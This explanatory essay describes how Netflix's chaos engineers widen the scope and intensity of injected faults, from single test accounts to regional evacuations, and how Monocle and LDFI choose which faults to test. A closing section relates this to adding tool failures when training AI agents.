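# Staged fault escalation in chaos engineering and its lessons for training AI agents

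## What chaos engineering is and why it starts small

Chaos engineering tests whether a running computer system keeps working when engineers deliberately make parts of it fail. Engineers at the video-streaming company Netflix named the practice in the mid-2010s, and they often illustrate it with bookmarks, a small internal service that remembers where each viewer stopped watching. If bookmarks fails, a film should still start, though from the beginning instead of from minute 45. To check this, engineers make the service fail for a sample of viewers and see whether those viewers can still start videos.

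*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes how this works. Software picks 1% of active users at random as the experiment group and another 1% as the control group. Each request from a user in the experiment group gets a tag as it enters Netflix's systems, and the tag travels with the request from one internal service to the next. When the code that would normally call bookmarks finds the tag, it returns an error without making the call. Bookmarks therefore fails for the experiment group but keeps running for the other 99% of users. Deliberately causing an error, a delay or an outage at a chosen point is called *fault injection*.

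The engineers judge the outcome mainly by stream starts per second, the number of videos that users successfully start each second. They want this number to stay within its *steady state*, the normal range of a metric that shows whether the system is serving its users. The normal range varies through the day, as stream starts rise around dinner time and fall overnight, but the pattern is regular enough that Netflix engineers plot last week's curve over today's to spot trouble. Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017), in *Chaos Engineering*, prefer this metric to internal ones such as processor load because it measures the service users receive, whereas a server can be heavily loaded without any viewer noticing. Their hypothesis for the bookmarks experiment is that stream starts will be about equal in the two groups, and a clear gap would count against it.

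An experimenter can make such a test larger by increasing its scope or its intensity. *Scope* is how much of the system or traffic receives the fault, here 1% of users. *Intensity* is how severe the fault is. In the bookmarks example, every call to bookmarks for those users fails; a milder fault would delay the calls by a fraction of a second or make one in ten fail. The *blast radius* is everything the experiment could harm, including parts it didn't target, and it can be much larger than the scope. Members of the Netflix team acknowledged in a 2017 O'Reilly book that some experiments meant for a small percentage of users set off cascading failures that reached others, and that they had to make emergency stops.

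The bookmarks experiment tests defences that seldom run. Netflix consists of hundreds of services that call one another over a network. Every call has a *timeout*, a limit on how long the caller waits for an answer. If a call fails, the caller can *retry* it, often on a different server. This helps when one machine is faulty, but not when every machine runs the same faulty code. In that case, the caller needs a *fallback*, a default response such as starting the film from the beginning or showing popular titles instead of personal recommendations. A *circuit breaker* stops calls to a service after too many failures and uses the fallback instead. One reason for this pause, according to Steeltoe's programming guide *Circuit Breakers*, is to give the failing service time to recover.

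Most error-handling code doesn't run on an ordinary day, so mistakes in it can go unnoticed until it is needed. Basiri, Behnam and colleagues cite a study in which 92% of catastrophic system failures came from incorrect handling of non-fatal errors.

The web page *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, whose current text dates from March 2019, gives a general method with four steps. Experimenters define a measurable steady state, hypothesise that it will continue in both the control group and the experiment group, introduce realistic events such as a crashed server or a severed connection, and look for a difference between the groups that would disprove the hypothesis. The page adds five principles for doing this well: build the hypothesis around steady state, vary real-world events, run the experiments in production, automate them, and minimise the blast radius. The last principle was added later.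 The article by Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, first published in *IEEE Software* in May 2016, lists only the other four and mentions in passing that restricting a fault to some users can reduce risk.

### From random servers to chosen accounts

Netflix built its tools in the same order as the principles appeared. In 2010 the company was about a year into a move from its own data centres to Amazon's cloud, where individual machines failed more often. In Netflix's *5 Lessons We've Learned Using AWS* (2010), John Ciancutti described Chaos Monkey, one of the first systems its engineers had built there, which killed server instances at random. He reasoned that an untested ability to survive failure probably won't work during an unexpected outage. Netflix (2011), introducing a "Simian Army" of such programs, compared the idea to puncturing your own tyre in the driveway on a Sunday afternoon to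 check that the spare holds air and that you remember how to fit it. Chaos Monkey ran in the middle of the business day, with engineers standing by.

Chaos Monkey shuts down a whole instance, which is the most intense fault that instance can suffer, and nobody chooses which customers were using it. Netflix could accept this because a well-built service runs on many interchangeable instances, so losing one should have little effect. Slow instances are a harder problem. *The Antifragile Organization* (Tseitlin, 2013) explains that engineers can replace a dead instance, but a half-healthy one keeps accepting requests, answering some correctly and making callers time out on others. Netflix wrote Latency Monkey to imitate that condition by adding artificial delays to the traffic between services. Very long delays could also imitate the loss of a whole service without shutting anything down.

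Latency Monkey exposed several weaknesses, which Evans lists in *Embracing Failure*, a talk from when Evans directed operations engineering at Netflix. Service owners did not know all of their dependencies, fallbacks could themselves fail, and second-order effects were hard to test. Some teams opted out. In *What I've learned doing chaos at Netflix*, Hochstein recalls that only Chaos Monkey was in use when Hochstein arrived, and says "Latency monkey was too dangerous". The slides do not explain the danger, but Evans's description of the mechanism suggests a likely cause. The tool was a filter on the receiving server, and engineers could apply it to all requests, to requests whose address matched a pattern, or to a percentage of requests. Because none of these settings could target a particular user, even a low percentage would have affected whichever customers happened to be calling, and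 engineers had no obvious way to try the fault on a single test account first.

Netflix announced Failure Injection Testing (FIT) on 23 October 2014. FIT moved the choice of what to disrupt to the point where requests enter the system. There, software can check which device or account a request comes from and tag it accordingly. FIT offers two kinds of fault, an error in place of a call and a delay before the call. Hochstein sums up the change as failures that are "scoped, not random". In his version of the bookmarks example, FIT fails the calls only for account 123456.

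Netflix was already escalating faults in stages, service by service, before FIT. Tseitlin describes how each new monkey ran first in a test environment, where engineers made repairs until they saw no ill effect on the user's experience. It then ran for a few months in production against services that had volunteered, and only later against every service that had not opted out. FIT added control over which customers and which requests a fault could affect. Evans lists "confidence building" for Latency Monkey tests among FIT's benefits, so FIT began partly as a way to prepare for that less precise tool.

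FIT could also inject faults on a large scale, for example into 10% of customer traffic, which was useful because some problems appear only when many calls fail together. Hochstein describes the dilemma as injecting enough faults to tell whether there is a vulnerability without harming customers needlessly. A fault on one account can show that the fallback for bookmarks works, but not whether the servers can handle the load when thousands of requests use the fallback at once. Experiments therefore have to grow after a small start, and the O'Reilly book continues the method through four stages that end with all traffic. Netflix later built its Chaos Automation Platform on top of FIT to compare the control and experiment groups automatically.

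### Why experiment on live customers at all

*Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale* (Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues, 2016) reports that Netflix had no test environment at the scale of production, the live system that serves real users, and that it ran all its failure tests in production on real traffic.

The Netflix engineers would want to experiment in production even if they had a full-size copy of the system. Basiri, Behnam and colleagues describe the kind of failure they are looking for with an example from Netflix. An overloaded server answers more and more slowly. A program that depends on it puts its outgoing requests in a queue with no upper limit, and the queue grows until the program runs out of memory and crashes. A test of either program alone would probably miss this, because the fault lies in how the two interact under load. The O'Reilly book lists other things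 a copy gets wrong: the data that has built up in databases and caches, the odd things users do, the constant changes by other engineers, and the systems of other companies. On Christmas Eve 2012, a problem in Amazon's load-balancing service, which Netflix did not control, caused a significant Netflix outage. The engineers are concerned that results from a copy may not hold in production, a problem of what social scientists call *external validity*, meaning whether a result holds outside the setting that produced it.

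This is a good argument for eventually running experiments in production, but a weaker one for starting there. The same book recommends a dry run in a test environment before the first live experiment, and it concedes that nobody should feed noise to the sensors of a self-driving car with unsuspecting passengers inside. It justifies production experiments on the grounds that a little harm now can prevent a large outage later. That reasoning holds only while the harm stays small, so the experiments depend on containment. Some people remained unpersuaded. Hochstein quotes a reviewer of a workshop proposal for the 2016 International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE), who wrote that the ICSE community should not endorse chaos engineering.

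A second restriction is that engineers should not test a fault they already expect to make the system fail. The O'Reilly book advises them to repair the weakness first, because the experiment is meant to find weaknesses nobody knew about. Breaking something known to be fragile might reveal how far the damage spreads, but it would harm customers, and engineers would still have to make the repair. Tseitlin likewise limits induced failures to those the system was designed to survive. The usual hypothesis is therefore that nothing noticeable will happen. When it turns out to be false, engineers study the cause, change the code or the configuration, and run the test again.

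### Agents whose tools never fail

A similar problem occurs in the training of AI agents. An *agent* is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling *tools*, which are programs such as a database search or a booking system. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts each training task many times. A checker scores each complete attempt, or *rollout*, and training makes behaviour that earns a higher score, or *reward*, more likely. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, point out that the tools in most such training are reliable, while deployed tools return errors, truncated answers or wrong ones. An agent that never meets a failed call in training is never rewarded for recovering from one. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) reports 24,510 errors among 177,700 tool returns, about 14%, from agents replayed on nine public benchmarks. *Bench2Robust* (2026)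 injects tool failures into existing benchmarks. It tested seven models on ten sets of tasks each, and performance fell in 69 of the 70 combinations, by as much as 46.7 percentage points. *PALADIN* (2025) attributes such brittleness to training that ignores tool failures. The benchmark figures alone don't establish this, because a broken tool makes a task harder for any agent, however it was trained.

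If the remedy is to inject faults during training, somebody has to decide how severe the faults should be at first and when to make them worse. Chaos engineers have made similar decisions since Netflix's Chaos Monkey, but they inject faults to test a system, which engineers then repair. Faults injected during training change the agent directly, for better or worse, and the agent may have little left to learn from faults it already handles easily. The rule of repairing known weaknesses before testing them therefore cannot be applied unchanged. How do chaos engineers decide when a wider or harsher fault is justified, how good is the evidence that their way of escalating works, and which parts of it still make sense when the faults are used to train an agent?

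## Widening the scope, from one test device to all traffic

*FIT* (Andrus, Gopalani and Schmaus, 2014) reports that most of Netflix's failure tests started on a single test account or device, moved to a small percentage of live requests, and then rose gradually to 100%. Three years later, the team's O'Reilly book set out four stages, which start and end at the same points but split the small live test in two. Engineers first let the affected requests spread across all the servers as usual, then send the same small share of users to only a few servers. Both tests put about the same number of users at risk, but they reveal different weaknesses.

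### Starting with test devices

At the smallest stage, the only user is a tester or a script. Andrus and colleagues describe a script that switches on a fault, opens Netflix on a device, browses several lists, picks a video and starts streaming. The device-testing teams first checked that this worked when only the services essential for streaming were available. They then began extending the script to fail each of the other services on its path, one at a time. Such a run can quickly show that a fallback is missing, or that an app displays an error instead of a default. If the video won't start on the test device, there is no reason to try the fault on customers.

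The script follows one route through the app, so engineers learn little from it about unusual accounts or devices missing from the test bench. It also adds almost no load.

No customer should be hurt at this stage, as long as the code that decides which requests get the fault works correctly. Netflix ships that code to every application in a shared library. Hochstein shows a log entry from a time when it failed with a null-pointer error, a common programming mistake, in the routine that matches a request against the list of faults to inject. The slides do not show whether viewers noticed. Hochstein advises testing the injection logic very thoroughly, because even an experiment aimed at one device relies on code that handles everyone's requests.

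### One per cent of users on 180 servers, or on two

The next stage affects real users. In what the O'Reilly book calls a small-scale *diffuse* experiment, the fault hits a small percentage of traffic, and the usual routing rules spread those requests over all the production servers. Engineers have to track the affected users separately. If those users made up 1% of the audience and the fault stopped all of them from watching, total stream starts would fall by only 1%, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation.

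A small-scale *concentrated* experiment overrides the routing so that everyone in the experiment group lands on a few chosen machines. The bookmarks example shows how much difference this makes. Basiri and colleagues (2019) assume that the API service, which calls the bookmarks service when a viewer's device needs it, runs on 180 servers and that the experiment affects 1% of users. They calculate figures only for the concentrated version, but the diffuse version's figures follow from the same assumptions.

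If the 1% are scattered, each of the 180 servers handles a few of them among its other users, and about 1% of its bookmark calls fail. Any further effect depends largely on the circuit breaker. Netflix services commonly used Hystrix, a library that wraps a risky call and supplies a timeout, a fallback and a breaker. According to Spring Cloud's guide to the library, *Circuit Breaker*, a Hystrix breaker opens by default when a caller has made at least 20 or so calls within ten seconds and more than 50% of them have failed. If a server made 1,000 bookmark calls in ten seconds, about ten would fail, but more than 500 would have to fail to open the breaker. The experiment therefore tests whether the timeout and fallback work for one request at a time, as they must during a brief network fault, but doesn't test the breaker.

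For the concentrated version, Netflix's Chaos Automation Platform (ChAP) copies the API service onto two new servers, about 1% of the usual 180, and sends the whole experiment group there. Each new server handles 0.5% of all users, close to the 0.56% that an ordinary API server handles, but all their bookmark calls fail, and their breakers open almost at once. The control group also gets two new servers, so a difference between the groups can't come from running on a small, freshly started cluster alone.

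| | 1% of users, spread out | 1% of users, on two servers | All users, normal routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| API servers where bookmark calls fail | 180 | 2 | 180 |
| Share of bookmark calls failing on each of them | about 1% | 100% | 100% |
| Share of all bookmark calls failing | about 1% | about 1% | 100% |
| Breakers, at the default setting | stay closed | open on 2 servers | open on 180 servers |

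For an API server in the concentrated test, the effect is therefore the same as a total failure of bookmarks, although 99% of users still have the service. The O'Reilly book recommends this test for finding bad fallbacks, hidden limits on resources and *lock contention*, in which parts of a program delay each other while waiting for the same thing. If the two servers stop responding, only the users sent to them should be affected.

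One of those hidden limits is the *thread pool*. A thread works on one call at a time, and Hystrix by default gives each wrapped call a pool of ten threads. Calls that fail instantly release their threads immediately, so the bookmarks experiment wouldn't fill the pool, but enough slow calls would. Suppose a server makes 50 calls a second and the fault delays each affected call by 900 milliseconds. Delaying 1% of the calls would occupy less than half a thread on average, while delaying all of them would require 45 threads, far more than the ten in the pool.

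Basiri and colleagues report a case much like this. They added about 900 milliseconds to one wrapped call, and the experiment servers began rejecting requests because all their threads were waiting. The rejected requests got the fallback, and then the breaker sent all requests to the fallback for a while. The timeout was too long for such a small thread pool and had to be shortened. A diffuse test with the same delay and the same number of users would probably have missed the problem.

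The need for this stage became clear only with experience. Used alone, Netflix's injection tool FIT left the affected requests mixed in with all the others. In slides for a talk on the 2019 paper's subject, Basiri contrasts FIT, which affects a random 10% of requests, with ChAP, which sends 1% to an experiment cluster and 1% to a control cluster and leaves the other 98% where they were. Hochstein uses the term "stickiness" for the underlying idea that a user stays in the same group, and the group on the same cluster, for the whole experiment. If FIT made a new random selection for every request, a viewer might hit the fault once, then press play again and succeed, and nobody could tell which group the viewer belonged to.

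### Turning the dial up to everyone

At the last stage, all traffic receives the fault and routing returns to normal. The experiment's effects appear on the company's main dashboards. They show whether Netflix as a whole still works when the service is down for everybody, which smaller experiments can only approximate. According to the O'Reilly book, this stage gives the most certainty and carries the most risk.

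The default breaker setting implies that harm does not grow in step with the percentage of users given the fault, although Andrus and colleagues' description of "gradually" dialling up to 100% suggests that it does. As engineers raise the bookmarks fault from 1% of users to 10% and then 40%, with normal routing, a growing share of calls fails on each API server, but its breaker stays closed. Somewhere past 50%, the breakers open on nearly all 180 servers at about the same time. An open breaker stops the calls of every user on that server, so users outside the experiment lose their bookmarks too. With the fault set to 55% of users, close to 100% of viewers would get the fallback. The O'Reilly book names circuit breakers as one way a large experiment reaches people who were never in it.

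Where the jump comes depends on settings that each team can change. In a Hystrix forum thread, *Understanding metrics and circuit breaker configuration properties* (Daniel, 2015), a user asked how to make a breaker open only if every request failed for a full minute. Matt Jacobs replied that the user could set the failure threshold to 100 and the window to 60,000 milliseconds. A breaker like that would stay closed during a diffuse fault on 90% of users, and the servers would keep making calls that mostly fail. The percentage of users affected is therefore a poor guide to how large a step is. An engineer who knows the breaker settings, the pool sizes and the spare capacity can place the stages on either side of the points where behaviour should change.

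### Why a fault that passes at 1% can still bring the system down

The two-server test reproduces a total failure on the servers it copies, but the effect on the rest of Netflix is still that of a 1% failure. The two servers call the ordinary shared versions of all other services, which receive as little extra work as in the diffuse test. Basiri's slides list copying several services at once as future work.

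This matters most for retries. Suppose a service becomes so slow that affected calls time out, and callers retry each one up to three times. If 1% of calls are affected, 100 calls turn into 103 attempts. If all of them are affected, they turn into 400. A service with 20% spare capacity could easily handle 103 attempts but would collapse under 400, and it would reach its limit once about 7% of calls were affected. Beyond that point, overload makes more calls time out, which leads to more retries. Engineers call this a *retry storm*. Sending the 1% to two servers doesn't help reveal one, since the slow service still receives only 103 attempts. Injected errors can hide the problem further, because FIT never sends the failed calls, so the "failed" service gets less traffic than normal during the experiment.

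People retry too. The O'Reilly book describes a hypothetical case, based on real events, in which one customer's phone loses its signal, stores up several hundred requests and sends them all when the signal returns. They all go to one server, because the service always sends a given customer to the same machine. That server can't keep up, so it answers from its cache, a fallback that takes very little processing. The software that adjusts the size of the cluster detects low processor use and shuts the server down. The remaining servers take over its work and switch to their caches as well, so the cluster shrinks again. Customers notice that their pages have become less personal and reload them, which adds more requests as the cluster shrinks, and eventually it fails.

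Each part of that system did what its designers intended, and a test of the cache fallback alone would have passed. Whether the loop starts also depends on how busy the servers are. One idle server among a hundred lowers the average processor load by about 1%, which triggers a shutdown only if the average was already near the limit. The same small experiment could pass in the busy early evening and start the loop late at night.

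Fallbacks can cause problems when they depend on a shared service. *A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments* (Basiri, Blohowiak and colleagues, 2017) describes three services, A, B and C, where A calls B and B calls C. When C becomes overloaded, B's fallback fails and B returns errors, so A falls back to calling C directly, which adds to C's load. Basiri and colleagues hoped that their platform, ChAP, would catch such cases before they caused outages. Their sample experiment diverts 0.3% of traffic, half of it to the experiment group. An experiment of that size could show engineers that A's fallback calls C, but it would add far too little load to overload C.

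Netflix's *Chaos Engineering Upgraded* (2015) describes an experiment that revealed a weakness only after engineers widened its scope. They were testing Subscriber, a service that handles some account management and checks who users are. They added 30 milliseconds to the traffic between Subscriber and its main cache, first for 20% of that traffic and then for 50%. The delay imitated an overstressed cache, which would push more work onto other parts of Subscriber. The engineers reported that the rate of video plays departed from normal at 50% but not at 20%, so if they had stopped at 20%, they would probably have considered Subscriber healthy. They made several changes, such as reducing the number of threads in a service that calls Subscriber, and later experiments confirmed that Subscriber had become more resilient.

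The O'Reilly book calls everything that goes down with a given component its *failure domain*. Teams draw these boundaries when they design a service, but the book notes that engineers are often surprised by which resources are shared, and that services their owners thought unimportant have caused outages. This is a reason to widen a fault even after the system has handled it easily, because a small test can't load a shared resource that nobody knew about.

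Small samples also miss small groups of users. Basiri and colleagues give the example of a smart television brand that few customers own. A fault could stop every one of those televisions from playing and barely change the total number of stream starts, whether the experiment covered 1% of users or 100%. They considered sampling more users of rarer devices but were reluctant to, because those users would then bear more of the risk.

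### Chaos Kong, the loss of a whole region

Netflix's largest exercise is Chaos Kong, which simulates the failure of an entire Amazon region, a group of data centres in one part of the world. The engineers can't switch a region off, so they redirect its viewers to the other regions. In the exercise that Netflix charted in 2015, plays in the western region fell while plays in the eastern region rose to match. The engineers mostly watched the total number of plays, which stayed on its usual smooth curve.

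Unlike failing bookmarks for everyone, Chaos Kong tests whether the surviving regions can carry the extra load and whether the machinery for moving viewers works. It doesn't make any particular call return an error, and it provides little evidence about whether the bookmarks fallback works. If three regions had equal traffic, emptying one would raise traffic in each of the other two by 50%. A failed exercise can therefore hurt both the viewers being moved and those already in the receiving regions.

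Some of the failures appear only at that scale. Luke Kosewski built Flow, the software that coordinates the move. In an interview for the QCon conference talk *Chaos Kong*, he explained that Netflix could overload the load balancers in healthy regions when it changed its records in DNS, the internet's address directory, to send devices there. Netflix avoided this by passing traffic between regions through its own proxy servers.

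Netflix had already tried a smaller exercise, and it had gone badly. Each region contains several *zones*, which are separate groups of data centres, and the exercise simulated the loss of one. Evans's slides for NANOG, a network operators' group, list what went wrong. Some applications had no configuration for calling servers in another zone. Elsewhere, badly matched timeouts let fallbacks prevent the switch to healthy servers, presumably because the caller accepted a default answer before it had tried another zone. A fallback that looks successful when one service fails can therefore hinder recovery when a whole zone fails. The team switched to a gentler exercise, taking servers out of service and shifting traffic in stages, and planned to return to simulated outages later.

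Netflix also moved traffic out of whole regions in stages. According to *How Netflix does failovers in 7 minutes flat* (Ramanujam, 2018), engineers first enlarged the receiving regions, then rerouted a small share of traffic and increased it step by step to 100%, and only then changed the DNS records. The steps gave each service time to add servers if the forecast of its load had been wrong. This took about 45 minutes on a good day, including about 35 minutes of waiting for new capacity. Netflix later kept servers running in reserve that could be added in about four minutes. The gradual steps were then no longer needed to make up for slow capacity and would only have prolonged the outage, so engineers moved all the traffic at once, and the total time fell to seven minutes.

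On 20 September 2015, Netflix faced a real regional failure when a fault in one of Amazon's database services spread to more than 20 other services in the US-EAST-1 region. Some large websites were intermittently unavailable over six to eight hours. Netflix had a brief dip in availability there and moved its traffic out of the region. Its engineers credit the Chaos Kong exercises, which had let them find and repair weaknesses beforehand. They had rehearsed moving traffic this way, but one outage can't show how they would have fared without the rehearsals.

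### Small experiments run by software, large ones watched by people

In Netflix's published accounts of ChAP, the size of each experiment is a setting, and it stays small: 0.15% of traffic in each group in the early paper, 0.5% in slides from another QCon talk, and 1% of users in the 2019 example. The accounts do not describe ChAP moving through the four stages automatically, for example by passing at 1% and going on to 10%. A 5% cap on the traffic that all simultaneous experiments may affect in a region also rules out the final stage. Hochstein lists the amount of traffic among the things that needed a lot of tuning. The O'Reilly book describes hypothetical experiments that change their own scope to find the point where behaviour shifts, but places them at the highest level of its maturity scale.

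At least one Netflix account, *Incident Management @ Netflix Velocity* (Hahn, 2018), describes adding a 50-millisecond delay to 1% of traffic, then 50%, then 100%, before trying longer delays. The slides do not identify who or what made the increases, and the sequence may be partly a joke, since it later includes an impossible delay of minus 500 milliseconds.

The large exercises are partly automated, with Flow and its successors moving traffic between regions while engineers watch the result. They differ from ChAP's experiments in how often they happen. Basiri and colleagues reported in 2016 that Chaos Monkey ran continuously on weekdays and Chaos Kong ran once a month. Netflix has continued the large exercises since then. Lynch (2025), in *Techniques Netflix Uses to Weather Significant Demand Shifts*, describes a service spread over four regions and lists failover tests among the things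 to run constantly. Lynch also recommends retrying only when a server has deliberately rejected a request, which makes retry storms less likely.

How often an experiment runs matters because its result goes out of date. In 2016, Netflix's engineers were changing code and settings hundreds of times a day. Kosewski remembers that in his early days at the company, three reliability engineers strengthened one service after another, and by the time they finished, so much code had changed that they had to start again. Small automated experiments can keep up with those changes, but they can't test shared capacity. A monthly evacuation does test it, but hundreds or thousands of changes follow before the next one. Neither shows what happens when a particular service, such as bookmarks, fails for every user, so engineers still have to decide whether that experiment is worth the risk.

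## Raising intensity and choosing the next fault

Engineers who keep an experiment at 1% of users still have to decide which dependency to break and how badly. A *dependency* is anything a service calls to do its work, as the API service calls bookmarks. At first, Netflix's engineers made these choices in meetings with each service team. In LaunchDarkly's *Testing in Production the Netflix Way*, the Netflix engineer Nora Jones recalls that teams created few experiments this way. She says the process was slow because nobody could keep in mind all the timeouts, retries and calls that go into a good experiment. Her colleagues so wrote Monocle, a service that collects this information from request traces, performance records and the settings of running servers, and then generates experiments for ChAP to run.

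### Three faults for each dependency

Basiri and colleagues reported in 2019 that Monocle generated three types of experiment: a delay just below the timeout, a delay just above it, and outright failure.

To set the delay just below the timeout, Monocle takes the highest configured timeout, subtracts the response time that 99% of calls stayed within over the past seven days, and adds a 5% buffer. Suppose the timeout is 1,000 milliseconds and 99% of calls finish within 200. The difference is 800 milliseconds, and adding 5% of that gives a delay of 840. A call that normally takes 100 milliseconds now takes 940 and still succeeds, but the few that normally take more than 160 time out. The fallback seldom runs, so the experiment mainly tests whether the caller keeps working while it waits. The caller may run out of threads, or the program that called it may time out first. Jones points out that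 normal response times can be so far below the timeout that nobody knows what would happen if calls took nearly that long.

The delay above the timeout is the highest timeout plus 5%, or 1,050 milliseconds in this example. Every call now fails, but only after the caller has waited for its timeout to expire. The experiment tests whether the timeout works, whether retries make things worse, and whether the fallback still works while threads are busy waiting. With outright failure, the caller gets an error immediately, so the experiment tests the fallback without tying up threads.

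Monocle tests delays on either side of the point where the caller's behaviour should change, instead of raising the delay gradually from a harmless value. This takes fewer experiments, but it assumes that a caller that copes with 840 milliseconds will also cope with 300. That could be wrong if the longer delay opens a circuit breaker, which protects the server, while the shorter one leaves the breaker closed and makes every page slow.

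The three faults also have no single order of severity. A failed call may be the worst fault for a viewer whose request needs the missing data. But a delay past the timeout is worse for the server, because each call occupies a thread for a full second and then fails anyway.

### How Monocle decides what to test first

Monocle multiplies four numbers to get a *criticality score* for each dependency, then multiplies that score by two more to get a *prioritisation score* for each experiment:

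criticality = dependency type × traffic × retry factor × interactions

prioritisation = criticality × safety × experiment weight

A dependency can be an *RPC client*, the code that sends calls to another service, or a Hystrix command that wraps such calls.

| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| Dependency type | 100 for a Hystrix command, 1 for an RPC client |
| Traffic: the highest share of incoming requests that used the dependency in the past seven days | 0 if under 0.1%; 10 if under 1%; 100 if under 10%; otherwise 1,000 |
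| Retry factor | 1 + the configured number of retries |
| Interactions | For a Hystrix command, the number of RPC clients it wraps; for an RPC client, the number of Hystrix commands that wrap it |
| Safety | +1 if safe, −1 if unsafe |
| Experiment weight | 3 for outright failure, 2 for a delay below the timeout, 1 for a delay above it |

A Hystrix command that 40% of requests use, with one retry and two RPC clients, has a criticality of 100 × 1,000 × 2 × 2 = 400,000. If all three experiments are safe, outright failure scores 1,200,000, the delay below the timeout 800,000, and the delay above it 400,000. An RPC client with the same traffic, one retry and one wrapper has a criticality of 2,000. Basiri and colleagues ranked Hystrix commands higher because they wanted to check the fallbacks first.

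Jones's slides for *Designing Services for Resilience Testing* (QCon SF, 2017) give an earlier version of the criticality score, which multiplied a value for the request rate by the number of retries and the number of Hystrix commands. Taken literally, that formula scores any dependency without retries as zero. The later version avoids this by adding one.

Monocle runs the highest-scoring experiments first, so it tries outright failure before either delay and starts with the dependencies whose failure could do the most harm. This order follows the team's estimate of where an experiment is most likely to find a serious weakness. Monocle doesn't need to start gently, perhaps with a small delay in something few customers use, because ChAP limits each experiment to a small share of users and Monocle leaves out experiments it classes as unsafe.

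Some evidence supports testing outright failure early. In QCon New York's *UNBREAKABLE*, Haley Tucker of the same team describes a service that was supposed to be non-critical and had many unit and integration tests, but still caused an outage for customers when it failed. Tucker adds in Gremlin's podcast *Break Things on Purpose* that every service in a chain may handle a fallback correctly and then pass it to a television or phone that can't handle it. But none of these accounts compares Monocle's order with another, so the weights of 3, 2 and 1 are best read as the engineers' judgement.

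A dependency that fewer than 0.1% of requests use scores zero, and Monocle runs only experiments with positive scores, so it never tests that dependency automatically. An engineer can still set up the test by hand. Tucker explains that the team didn't want to bother with something called once a week, or even once a minute. But if a service receives 10,000 requests a second, the cut-off can also exclude a dependency that handles nearly 600 calls a minute. Some rare calls may also matter a great deal to the customers who make them.

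### Which experiments Monocle leaves out

Monocle gives an experiment a safety score of −1, which makes the whole product negative, in cases such as these:

- Engineers have put the dependency on a list of exclusions.
- Monocle has no recent data about the dependency.
- The dependency has a critical weakness, such as an RPC client without a Hystrix command around it.
- An engineer has recorded that its failure affects stream starts, downloads, logins or sign-ups.
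- The experiment would make calls fail outright, and there is no fallback.
- The experiment would delay calls, and the dependency both lacks a fallback and has a timeout that needs adjusting.

A configured fallback isn't enough to make outright failure safe. Tucker says Monocle also checks whether the fallback has succeeded in the last four days. If it has been failing, Monocle reports this to the service's owners and doesn't run the experiment.

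Some configuration faults can be found without an experiment. Jones gives the example of a Hystrix command that times out after 500 milliseconds. One of its RPC clients waits up to 200 milliseconds per attempt and retries once, which fits within that limit. Another can wait 600 milliseconds, also with one retry, so Hystrix may abandon the call before the retry finishes. Jones says that after many experiments the team could recognise such patterns in configuration files, so it needed fewer experiments in production.

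Monocle won't repeat a failed experiment until a person has looked at the result and, as Jones describes it, confirmed that they have fixed whatever needed fixing. Engineers can also record a known impact, which blocks further experiments on that dependency. At the time of the talk, the team was working on adding these records automatically when experiments fail. This follows the rule of repairing a known weakness before testing it again, but it means that somebody has to study every failure. Basiri and colleagues found this slow and tedious. A member of their team had to confirm that each apparent weakness was real, because too many false alarms would make service owners stop trusting the results. Tucker says the team kept switching Monocle on and off because it found problems faster than people could trace their causes, which might be three layers down in the system while the damage appeared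 two layers up.

### What the delay experiments found

Basiri and colleagues' main example of a weakness found by Monocle is the 900-millisecond delay that filled a thread pool. The timeout was much longer than 99% of calls needed, so the engineers could shorten it and lose few calls that would have succeeded. A test that made calls fail outright would probably have missed the problem, because such calls don't tie up threads. A dependency that passes the highest-priority test may therefore still fail a lower-priority one.

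*Learning to Bend but Not Break at Netflix*, Tucker's slides from QCon New York, describes a similar case. The playback service depended on a licence service and had no fallback for calls to it. These calls were involved in 88.85% of the cluster's traffic but had a pool of only ten threads on each server. An experiment added 376 milliseconds to each call, which limited each server to at most about 27 of them a second. The experiment produced timeouts and rejected calls, and it opened the circuit breaker. Engineers tested the fix with the same tool before releasing it. After a day, an engineer on the licensing team reported that every negative measure for these calls had improved drastically, some of them tenfold.

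This case also shows why a delay can be useful where outright failure is unacceptable. Without a fallback, failing the licence calls would have stopped people from watching.

According to Tucker's slides, the automated experiments found 14 vulnerabilities and caused no outages. The slides don't give the number of experiments, so the rate of discovery is unknown. The absence of outages is encouraging, but Monocle had already excluded the experiments its engineers thought most likely to cause one.

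### Choosing combinations of faults

Monocle tests one dependency at a time, but Tucker says most Netflix outages come from "some crazy combination of things going wrong". Testing combinations quickly becomes impractical. InfoQ's *Monkeys in Labs Coats* (2016) reports a rough calculation by the computer scientist Peter Alvaro for a system of 100 services. Failing each service by itself takes 100 experiments, but failing every set of seven takes 16 billion. There are 2<sup>100</sup> combinations in all.

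Alvaro worked with Netflix engineers on a method called *lineage-driven fault injection* (LDFI), which works backwards from requests that succeeded. A trace of such a request shows which services contributed to the result. If the system has several ways to produce that result, a harmful combination of faults must block all of them. LDFI searches for the smallest sets of faults that would block every known way to produce the result.

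Alvaro and colleagues tried the method on "App Boot", the request that loads the first lists of videos when a member opens Netflix. An early trace showed the API service getting those lists from a cache. LDFI suggested crashing the cache, and FIT did so for a matching request. The request still succeeded, and the new trace showed why: the API had called a service named MAPLOLOMO, which put the lists together with help from several others, including GPS Frontend. There were now two known routes. Leaving aside the services they share, a combination that breaks the request has to satisfy a formula like this:

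cache fails AND (MAPLOLOMO fails OR GPS Frontend fails OR another service on that route fails)

A *SAT solver*, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, finds the combinations of faults worth trying. LDFI will never again crash the cache by itself, because the request would survive. Every experiment either finds a bug or adds another route to the formula, which rules out many combinations. LDFI therefore escalates by number of faults, adding a second one only where the system has survived the first.

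Netflix had to adapt the method to live traffic. Engineers couldn't replay a customer's request, so they treated requests that used the same set of services as repeats of one another, and trained a classifier to predict that set when a request arrived. They judged success from reports sent by viewers' devices, because a server could return "200 OK" even when the viewer saw an error. Each experiment affected several requests, and engineers recorded a bug only if more than 75% of them failed. Some faults broke the error reporting, so engineers treated a missing report as a failure.

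LDFI covered App Boot in just under 200 experiments and found 11 critical failures that could have stopped customers from streaming, several of which involved combinations of faults. Alvaro and colleagues called the results preliminary. They compared the 200 experiments with the 2<sup>100</sup> possible combinations, but nobody would have tried all of those. A more useful comparison would be with 200 experiments chosen by engineers, or with failing each service in turn, which could presumably have found the bugs that needed only one fault.

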